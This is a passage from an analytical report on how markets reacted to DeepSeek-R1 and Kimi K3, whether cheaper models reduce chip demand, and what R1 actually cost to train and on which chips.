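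Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, found that investors in mainland China drew a different conclusion about the suppliers of computing power. The study covered 152 AI companies listed there. From R1's release on 20 January through the next ten trading days, their cumulative abnormal return averaged 5.9%. For companies that supply chips, servers and other computing equipment or services, it was 15.1% over the same period and 28.7% over twenty days. For companies that apply AI in fields such as education and health care, it was 4.9% after ten days but -1.4% after twenty.

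Li's overall estimate depends heavily on which index the shares are compared with. The main analysis uses the CSI 300, which covers large Chinese companies. When Li substituted the CSI 1000, which covers smaller ones, the ten-day gain shrank to 1.1% and the twenty-day result went from a 3.6% gain to a 4.2% loss. Li nevertheless describes the findings as robust. The study also counts each company once for every day in the window, which turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations and makes the results look more certain than they are.

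The rise in Chinese computing suppliers' share prices is large enough to take more seriously. Li attributes it to unmet demand for computing power, which R1 did not remove. Investors may also have expected Chinese suppliers to benefit from American restrictions on Nvidia. In either case, investors in China bought shares in computing suppliers while Americans were selling such shares, though both groups had seen the same model and the same cost figure. The buyers seem not to have taken R1 as a sign that demand for chips would fall, which was only one possible reading.

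Three further studies add less. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) found a significant negative reaction in American chip shares. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, found negative abnormal returns for 11 large American technology companies before, during and after the release. The losses before the release cast some doubt on the method, because hardly any investors were thinking about R1 then. Adelabu and Popoola (2026), in *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns*, studied the size of daily swings in the shares of the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. They found that bad news about AI, such as a new competitor, increased the swings more than good news did, and that volatility spread between the companies, especially Nvidia and AMD.

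An event study can show that a fall was unusually large and probably caused by the news. To show that the fall was too large, a researcher would also need an estimate of how much R1 should have changed Nvidia's future profits, and none of these papers provides one.

### The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026

Eighteen months after R1, another Chinese release coincided with a fall in share prices. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a large model close to the frontier, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Taboga compared the price changes in the two episodes:

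| Company or index | R1: 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies had the heaviest losses. Nvidia was hit hardest in 2025, while the heaviest losses in Taboga's comparison for 2026 were at Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models.

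Taboga thinks R1 and K3 gave investors different kinds of news. R1 seemed to show that companies could make and run AI for much less, which threatened chip sellers. K3 showed that there was another good supplier at about the existing price. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models at the time. K3 also used more tokens than most models to reach an answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. R1 had cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview.

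On this reading, K3 most threatened companies that sold similar models and had little other business. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have large businesses in other fields, and their shares barely moved. Tolomia (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever*, quotes a Bank of America analyst who likewise thought K3 shifted "the burden of proof to other independent AI labs".

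Taboga warns against reading too much into the comparison. The figures are plain price changes, not adjusted for market movements as they would be in an event study. Companies were reporting quarterly results in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares generally and reacting to a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news may have added to the effect of a release or offset part of it, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the price change. Taboga also had to choose when each window began and ended, and picked dates that matched market commentary.

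Press reports from the time give some reason for this caution. Gordon (2026) notes in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that a sell-off in chip shares was already under way when K3 appeared. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7% on 17 July, even though it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit.

News about costs and news about suppliers were also harder to separate than Taboga's account suggests. Gordon thought investors saw K3 as a challenge to the belief that American companies could keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones on computing. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, similarly linked the fall to a Chinese model performing so well with less computing power. Some of the fear from January 2025 had evidently survived. But Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone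 that K3 "doesn't really change anything" in this respect, because it is so large that running it well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million a rack.

### Whether investors had learned from DeepSeek

Nvidia's smaller fall after K3 in 2026 is weak evidence that investors had learned not to sell chip shares whenever a good Chinese model appeared. K3 came without R1's startling cost claim, so Nvidia should have fallen less even if nobody had learned anything. Analysts did have the earlier episode in mind, and Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, reported that they expected demand for computing power to keep rising after K3.

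Investors did react faster to K3, in about a day compared with a week for R1. By 2026 they were evidently watching Chinese laboratories closely and no longer needed a hit app to notice a model.

Investors in 2026 also had reasons to worry that did not exist in January 2025. Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, told Ji and Pedone that K3 could be a more damaging shock than DeepSeek because the industry had built so much more since then. The more money companies have put into data centres, the more they lose if cheap models force down the price of AI. An investor could accept that the January 2025 fall in share prices was an overreaction and still have good reason to sell in 2026.

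DeepSeek's next major model, V4, is a fairer comparison with R1 than K3 is. DeepSeek released it in April 2026 at a very low price, which was $0.87 per million output tokens by July. Like R1, it was news about cost, and because it could run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, it gave investors an extra reason to doubt Nvidia's future sales. Gordon writes that it did not shock markets quite as much as its predecessor. The smaller reaction would fit with investors having come to doubt that cheap models mean fewer chips, but V4 was also long awaited, and expected news moves prices less.

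## Whether cheaper models reduce the demand for chips

The belief that cheap models mean fewer chips rests on three premises:

- A company can train and run a model near the frontier with far less compute than investors had assumed.
- Other developers can copy the methods, so the saving spreads well beyond DeepSeek.
- Developers and their customers will not use up the saving by training larger models or by using AI more.

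If all three are true, data-centre owners need fewer chips than the forecasts behind Nvidia's share price assumed. How much compute DeepSeek saved is a separate dispute. Even if the headline cost was accurate, the sell-off could have been a mistake, because demand for chips still depended on what people did with the saving.

If Nvidia's share price already assumed rapid growth in chip sales, slower growth than expected would have justified a lower price, even if sales did not fall. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* quotes analysts at US Tiger Research, who wrote that the critical question for shareholders was whether capital expenditure could keep growing at the same pace in 2026.

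### The Jevons paradox

The opposing argument comes from the 19th-century English economist William Stanley Jevons. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, summarises his point that better steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people used it more widely. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where a gain in efficiency raises the total consumption of a resource.

It does not happen every time. For AI, the relevant sum is:

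total compute = number of answers × compute per answer

If the compute needed per answer falls tenfold and people ask for fifteen times as many answers, total compute rises by half (15 × 0.1 = 1.5). If they ask for only five times as many, total compute halves (5 × 0.1 = 0.5).

Economists express the condition through the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If prices fall in step with the compute per answer, and ε is the same at every price, then a k-fold gain in efficiency multiplies total compute by

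k^(ε − 1)

Total compute rises if ε is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1. In the example, fifteenfold growth in use corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.18, and fivefold growth to about 0.70. A fairly small difference in elasticity can therefore separate a boom for chipmakers from a slump. The formula applies only if sellers pass the saving on, because customers have no new reason to use more if sellers keep it as profit.

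With reasoning models, an answer can take as much compute as before even when each token takes less. If a token needs a tenth of the compute but the model writes ten times as many tokens before it answers, the total compute is unchanged. According to Taboga, Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens to complete a standard set of tests, while the median model wrote about 63 million.

Training differs from answering questions because a developer has little reason to train last year's model again. It may instead spend the saving on training a stronger model, in which case its training bill stays the same.

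### Who made the argument in early 2025

On 27 January, the day of the sell-off, Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. The next day, three Bank of America analysts used the same term in a note to clients, as Fortune (2025) reported. They expected companies to adopt AI faster as chatbots and agents became "simultaneously smarter and cheaper".

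An Nvidia spokesperson listed three "scaling laws", or ways to improve a model by using more compute. Developers can use it in the first long stage of training, in later stages of training, or to let the model reason for longer while it answers. According to the spokesperson, R1 was an example of the third, and the other two still applied.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, answered a question about DeepSeek on the company's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025) on 4 February. He said that the cost of using AI would keep falling, "which will make more use cases feasible". He also said that the share of spending on running models rather than training them had been rising for three years, and that reasoning models would speed this up.

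All three companies had an interest in the argument. Nvidia sells the chips, while Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computing power and had to justify large budgets to their shareholders. Nadella's post also gives no estimate of how far use would rise, so his argument is consistent with both the fivefold and the fifteenfold case.

On the same call, Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, gave a more concrete reason to expect strong demand. Google's cloud business had ended 2024 with more orders for its AI products than it had capacity to fill. A company with such a backlog can use a more efficient model to serve waiting customers, and has no need to cancel chip orders until it has caught up.

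### Nvidia's sales after R1

Nvidia's revenue did not fall. The figures for October 2024 and July 2025 in this table are worked back from the growth rates that Nvidia published later:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | about $35 billion |
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| July 2025 | about $47 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
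| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia's revenue more than tripled between the quarter to October 2024, the last full one before R1's release, and the quarter to October 2026. Annual growth was 62% in the quarter to October 2025. It reached 106% in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026), and was 103% in the quarter after that, when the data-centre business brought in about 93% of revenue. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

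Higher prices, rather than more chips, could account for some of the rise in revenue. But Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs in the latest quarter, against 73.4% a year earlier, so a higher margin explains very little of the doubling. The figures also leave out part of the market, since Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them in its data centres alongside Nvidia's.

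### What the largest buyers spent

Eight days after the sell-off, Alphabet announced that it planned capital expenditure of about $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Analysts had expected about $58 billion, according to Deccan Herald (2025). This counts against even the cautious version of the sellers' case, because one of the world's largest buyers of computing equipment had seen R1 and planned to spend 29% more than analysts had expected.

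Alphabet's shares fell 9% in after-hours trading that day. Its cloud revenue had missed analysts' expectations, but investors were also growing cautious about the spending. Nvidia's shareholders had just been worried that companies like Alphabet would spend too little.

Other buyers had similar budgets. Meta had kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion, and Thurrott's *Alphabet/Google Revenues Up 12 Percent to $96.47 Billion* compared Alphabet's plan with Microsoft's recent figure of $80 billion. Alphabet and Meta were soon spending faster than planned. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet spent about $24 billion, almost a third of its original budget for the year, and Meta spent about $19 billion.

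Budgets for 2026 were larger again. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled them together with the companies' quarterly spending:

| Company | Spent, third quarter of 2025 | Spent, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $24 billion | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | about $36 billion | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
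| Meta | about $19 billion | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $35 billion | about $45 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| All four | about $114 billion | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The 2025 column is calculated from the growth rates Fitzgerald gives, and Microsoft's quarterly figures are the total minus the other three companies' figures.

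Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 is more than two and a half times what it planned in February 2025. US Tiger Research asked whether growth would hold up, and it did. The four companies together spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, and they told investors to expect higher spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion between July and October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not weaker demand.

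Capital expenditure covers more than chips. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a fall in demand for chips.

A company can expect much cheaper AI and still spend more. When reporting its results, Meta told investors that its AI model Muse takes a great deal of compute to run, and that it hopes to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. It also raised the lower end of its spending plan by $5 billion. Meta expects the improvement to make Muse profitable once it has enough revenue, so it treats efficiency as a reason to expand the service.

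### Whether cheap models caused the rise

Taboga calls these developments "Jevons paradox in practice". He points to OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Its customers used 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week in July 2026, roughly a hundred times as many. Some of that growth probably came from customers who had previously bought tokens elsewhere, so the increase overstates the growth in AI use as a whole.

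Studies of how buyers respond to prices give the paradox much less support. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities just above one and concluded that this left "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". The formula implies that, with an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold fall in price raises use about 12.6-fold but total compute by only 26%, whereas Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year.

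*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, is even more sceptical. It describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that when prices fall, use grows too little to keep total spending from falling. Businesses with important tasks paid high prices for the best models, and many nearly free models attracted little use. The study did find some evidence of the paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people began using for far more tasks.

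These estimates may be too low for the long run. In the first weeks after a price cut, buyers can only do more of what they already do, because new products take years to build. Electricity, for example, was at first used mainly for lighting. But nobody can yet measure long-run elasticity for a product this new, so the estimates are still a reason to doubt that lower prices caused most of the growth in demand.

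Better models are the more likely cause of rising demand for chips. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what developers charge for their models, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years. Prices of the most advanced models showed no clear downward trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as others. Customers who chose those models paid a high price for something earlier models could not do, which raises demand for chips independently of the Jevons paradox.

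According to the same study, competition began to drive token prices down faster in May 2024. R1 came out eight months later, so it added to price competition that was already under way. OpenAI's o1 and the Stargate plan also came before the sell-off. R1 may have increased demand by showing many more people what a reasoning model could do, but no one has separated its effect from that of other causes.

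Companies may have bought fewer chips than they would have without efficient models. The sellers' reasoning would then be partly right, but their forecast was still wrong, because they expected orders to disappoint and orders instead grew faster than analysts had assumed. Hassabis's judgement looks right on this point, whether or not Nadella's explanation is.

### Who is paying for the chips

Even real demand for chips can fade, because the companies that buy them have to earn the money back. The four largest buyers had a combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

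Smaller buyers depend partly on Nvidia itself. *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026) describes how the company has helped AI start-ups borrow money to buy its chips. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that this support makes it harder to judge how many chips customers would buy without it. In spring 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, reportedly questioned internally how the company chose the borrowers and valued its guarantees. In November she told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support.

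The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, is investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to press reports that month. The exact subject is unclear, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*, linked the fall in share prices at the time to wider doubt about whether the money and debt behind the AI build-out would pay off. If they do not, Nvidia's sales could still fall sharply because its customers had bought too many chips. That is nearly the opposite of what investors feared in January 2025.

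## What R1 cost to train and on which chips

In early 2025 people used "what R1 cost" to mean several sums. DeepSeek had published the cost of the final training run for its base model, V3. It had not said what it spent on turning V3 into R1, on the experiments that led to both models, or on buying its chips. Another sum was the price users paid for R1, which DeepSeek could set as low as it liked, whatever it had spent on training.

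### The $5.576 million

DeepSeek gave the figure in its technical report on V3 in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and counted the work in chip-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. Each trillion tokens of training text took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million. Later stages of training, mostly to let V3 handle longer texts, brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

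2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The dollar figure is an estimate, not a bill that anyone paid. DeepSeek runs most of its own data centres, and the assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour stands in for the cost of owning and operating the chips. Assuming a different rent changes the dollar figure but not the amount of computing. For example, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported, but priced them at $2.9 million, well under $2 each.

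Many people doubted the hours themselves. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) checked them with a standard rule of thumb, that training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts". Most of its parameters belong to small groups, the experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token, so 37 billion parameters are active at a time:

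6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

DeepSeek's 55-day training run for V3 used 2,048 H800s at about 23% of their theoretical top speed, which is unspectacular. Epoch AI concluded that the reported GPU hours were, if anything, high for such a model, and found no evidence of underreporting. The check relies on DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens, which is in line with other models of V3's size.

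### The added training that made R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 did not say how much the model cost to train. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report published four days after the sell-off, suggested that DeepSeek left the cost out deliberately. It argued that reinforcement learning on this scale needs a lot of computing, so a cost figure would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than it had implied. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was about $1 million.

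DeepSeek published its own number in September 2025, in the supplement to a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025):

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (512 chips for about 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (512 chips for about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
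| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from V3's base by reinforcement learning alone. It reasoned well, but its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek cleaned up some of these answers and used them as examples to train R1, so R1's total cost should include the cost of R1-Zero.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the $294,000 is in addition to the $5.576 million. The total is $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" was about right for the final runs. *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025) attributed the $294,000 to 512 chips running for 80 hours, but that accounts for only $82,000.

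The $294,000 is less than a third of Epoch AI's guess, but that guess depended heavily on how many answers the model produced at each training step, which DeepSeek had not disclosed. The figure is also plausible because a similar project had a similar cost. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax spent $530,000 on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, using 512 H800s for three weeks. Both figures come from the developers. If DeepSeek's is correct, Patel and colleagues were wrong to suspect a large hidden cost at this stage.

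### Whether DeepSeek misled or was misread

In the V3 report, DeepSeek wrote that its costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leave out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a design to see how much it contributed. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* criticised the "cited numbers" as not yet true. After a reader pointed out the passage in the V3 report, Interconnects added a note that the criticism was mostly about how the public had interpreted the figure.

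Hassabis's complaint in February 2025 that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final training round was accurate, but DeepSeek had already disclosed this. The exaggeration came mostly from people who compared its figure with other companies' much broader spending, or who left out the qualification. Even a careful paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), repeated a claim that V3 had cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models.

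DeepSeek encouraged the misreading a little. The V3 report's opening summary highlights the low number of chip-hours for the model's "full training", but the exclusions come later. The *Nature* supplement labels its table as the training costs of R1, although the total omits the base model. According to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the company and its founder largely disappeared from public view after January 2025, when a short statement could have cleared up the confusion. DeepSeek presented its figure favourably, but the figure seems to be true, and this falls well short of a false claim about compute. Hassabis's other argument, that DeepSeek saved compute by training on Western models' outputs, doesn't affect the count of chip-hours.

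### The cost of getting to the final run

DeepSeek has not published what it spent on experiments, but other companies' accounts give some idea of the scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of companies' final runs with their total R&D computing spending. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest included trial runs, unreleased models and the generation of training data.

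If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, final runs costing $5.87 million would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million for research computing. This range is rough because it rests on only three companies, and Denain and Wu's estimates have wide margins of error. But it suggests that the full computing bill was several times the famous figure, perhaps ten times, though far less than the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

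The computing time spent on experiments adds up quickly. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an openly published model, describes testing four values of the learning rate, a setting that controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Each test used 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing this one setting for one stage of training therefore took almost 37,000 chip-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek reports for the last stage of R1.

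Staff were a further cost. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees, and wrote that it had reportedly offered some candidates over $1.3 million. They also wrote that a team took several months to develop multi-head latent attention, a way of reducing the memory a model needs while it answers. DeepSeek introduced it in V2, the predecessor of V3, so V3's cost doesn't include that work.

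### The H800 and the export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and its more powerful successor, the H100. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that calculates just as fast but has slower connections to other chips. Epoch AI puts the speed of one common kind of data exchange at about 100 gigabytes a second for the H800 and 225 for the H100.

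The American government banned the H800 as well in October 2023. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek also disclosed in the *Nature* supplement that it had used A100s for early experiments with a smaller model. It may have obtained these chips legally, because High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any ban.

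Slow connections are a particular problem for a model like V3. Its experts sit on different chips, and each token's data must go to eight of them at each of 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated that sending the data out would take more than 11 days if all of it went over the network between servers. Training also involves several other transfers of this kind, so moving data could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by calculating while data was in transit, and by more often sending each token to experts on chips near each other.

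DeepSeek's engineers had worked around the weakness that the export rules created. But their H800s were no slower at calculation than the same number of H100s. Descriptions of the H800 as a second-rate chip made the low cost seem more remarkable than it was.

Sources disagree about how much export controls held DeepSeek back. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) records that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. Dario Amodei replied in effect, in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than American companies. He was arguing for stricter controls, so he needed to explain why a good Chinese model did not mean the existing controls had failed.

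### How many chips DeepSeek had

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware comes from Patel and colleagues. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The Hopper generation also includes the H20, another model for China that was still legal to sell there. Patel and colleagues estimated that all of DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history.

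These sums cover much more than the cost of V3 or R1. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading, and DeepSeek used them to serve customers and develop other models. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the estimated total, for less than two months. The ratio of $1.6 billion to $5.576 million therefore doesn't show how much, if at all, DeepSeek understated its costs.

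A garbled version of the estimate also spread. Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, said he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, according to Mercer and colleagues. Amodei said the same in interviews and later corrected himself. The difference matters because Nvidia could never legally sell H100s to China. Amodei wrote that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Sun and Mackenzie reported in February 2025 that American authorities were looking into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through Singapore.

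The estimate is most useful for testing the idea that a newcomer could now build a near-frontier model for $6 million. Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at roughly $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, buying the 2,048 chips used for V3's final run would cost about $41 million. A company could rent them instead, but it would still need the research and the people.

### Whether the cost was on trend

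Even at face value, $5.576 million might have been nothing unusual for late 2024. Amodei guessed that better methods and chips were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models, to work out what V3 ought to have cost:

- Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote the essay in January 2025, for "a few $10M's". A model as good should by then have cost three to four times less.
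- V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount that Amodei compared to a further twofold difference in training cost.
- A model like V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet (4 × 2 = 8).

Amodei gave no exact cost for Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, a smaller drop than the trend would predict. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best", and that the news was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving. This calculation puts numbers on Hassabis's claim that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve".

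The conclusion depends on the fourfold rate, which was Amodei's guess. In 2020 his team had published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year for better methods alone. At that rate, V3 would have been expected to be only about 3.4 times cheaper to train than Sonnet, and training it for $5.576 million would have been a remarkable achievement. Amodei had reasons to think that progress had sped up, and Patel and colleagues also cite estimates of fourfold a year. But both the rate and the judgement of V3's quality were Amodei's, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek.

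Published estimates for older models allow a second test. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives costs for their final runs, based on the price of renting the computing power. Like DeepSeek's figure, they exclude experiments and staff:

| Model | Released | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | $192 million |
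| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | $170 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $5.576 million |

V3 cost one-fourteenth as much as GPT-4, but came out 21 months later. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall about elevenfold in 21 months, so a model as good as GPT-4 would have cost around $7 million by December 2024. V3 cost slightly less than that and was better than GPT-4, so it was ahead of the trend, but by much less than the fourteenfold difference suggests. None of the older models cost close to the $280 million that the "one-fiftieth" claim implies.

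Llama 3.1 is the hardest case for Amodei's argument, because Meta released it only five months before V3. Part of the thirtyfold gap in dollars comes from the assumed rental price of the chips. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours, so the Stanford estimate works out at about $5.50 an hour, against DeepSeek's $2. In chip-hours the gap is elevenfold, a comparison the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made in December 2024 in a post quoted by Simon Willison. Amodei's trend would explain less than a twofold difference over five months.

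Most of the rest comes from V3's design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3 was therefore much cheaper to train than Llama, the best open-weight model of the previous summer, and investors who noticed this were right. Any who took Llama as typical of what the leading laboratories could do were mistaken. Sonnet is a better guide to that, and the saving looks ordinary when V3 is compared with Sonnet.

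Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, because developers kept training more ambitious ones. DeepSeek was aiming at a level that others had already reached, so its training cost was not a good guide to the cost of the next advance.

### What users paid

R1 cost developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for o1. A 1,000-token question that took 10,000 tokens to reason through and answer would cost about 2 cents with R1 and 62 cents with o1. R1's output price was also lower than that of ordinary models that did no long reasoning. Stanford HAI lists February 2025 output prices per million tokens of $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $5 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and $3.50 for Llama 3.1-405B.

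These prices are poor evidence of how efficiently R1 ran, because a price includes the seller's profit. Epoch AI thought that most of the difference came from OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost. Patel and colleagues likewise suspected that DeepSeek was selling without profit to win customers. They attributed part of the low price to multi-head latent attention, which cut the memory that each query needs for earlier text by about 93%, so the same chips could serve more users.

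The reason for the saving hardly mattered to customers, and DeepSeek could not easily undo it by raising its price. Anyone could run R1, so other companies could offer it too. Taboga notes that this tied R1's price to the cost of renting chips instead of to one seller's decision.

Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price, and that the model beat R1 on the three benchmarks for which Google gave results. They said three benchmarks gave an incomplete picture, but thought the model compared well with R1. It did not cause similar excitement, which they attributed to Google's weak marketing and to the surprise that R1 came from China.

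## How far R1 relied on Western models

Hassabis did not explain what he meant when he said that R1 was not built "de novo". In the same answer he said that DeepSeek had relied on Western models and trained on their outputs. A developer can depend on other people's work in at least four ways:

- It can use methods that others have published.
- It can train on web pages that happen to contain other models' answers.
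- It can deliberately collect a rival model's answers and train on them, which is distillation.
- It can do so in breach of the terms on which the rival offers its model.

DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 depended on published methods and on web text containing OpenAI models' answers. It denies that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, so deliberate distillation for R1 remains an allegation. A breach of OpenAI's terms would matter in court, but it has no bearing on how capable DeepSeek is, because a model learns the same thing from an answer whether or not its developer had permission to use it.

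If using published research counts as reliance, R1 was not "de novo". It is built on Google's transformer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a revised version of the company's paper on the model, describes its reinforcement learning method as a simplification of a 2017 method, which OpenAI researchers had developed. But no recent language model would be "de novo" by that standard. OpenAI's models, for example, are also transformers.

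### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's reply

In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. According to Scientific American, this could have improved R1 while using fewer resources. The magazine's description of the allegation includes no account records, transcripts or quantities, so outsiders can test little of it. It also does not specify whether the outputs were supposedly used to train the base model, V3, or in the later training that turned V3 into R1.

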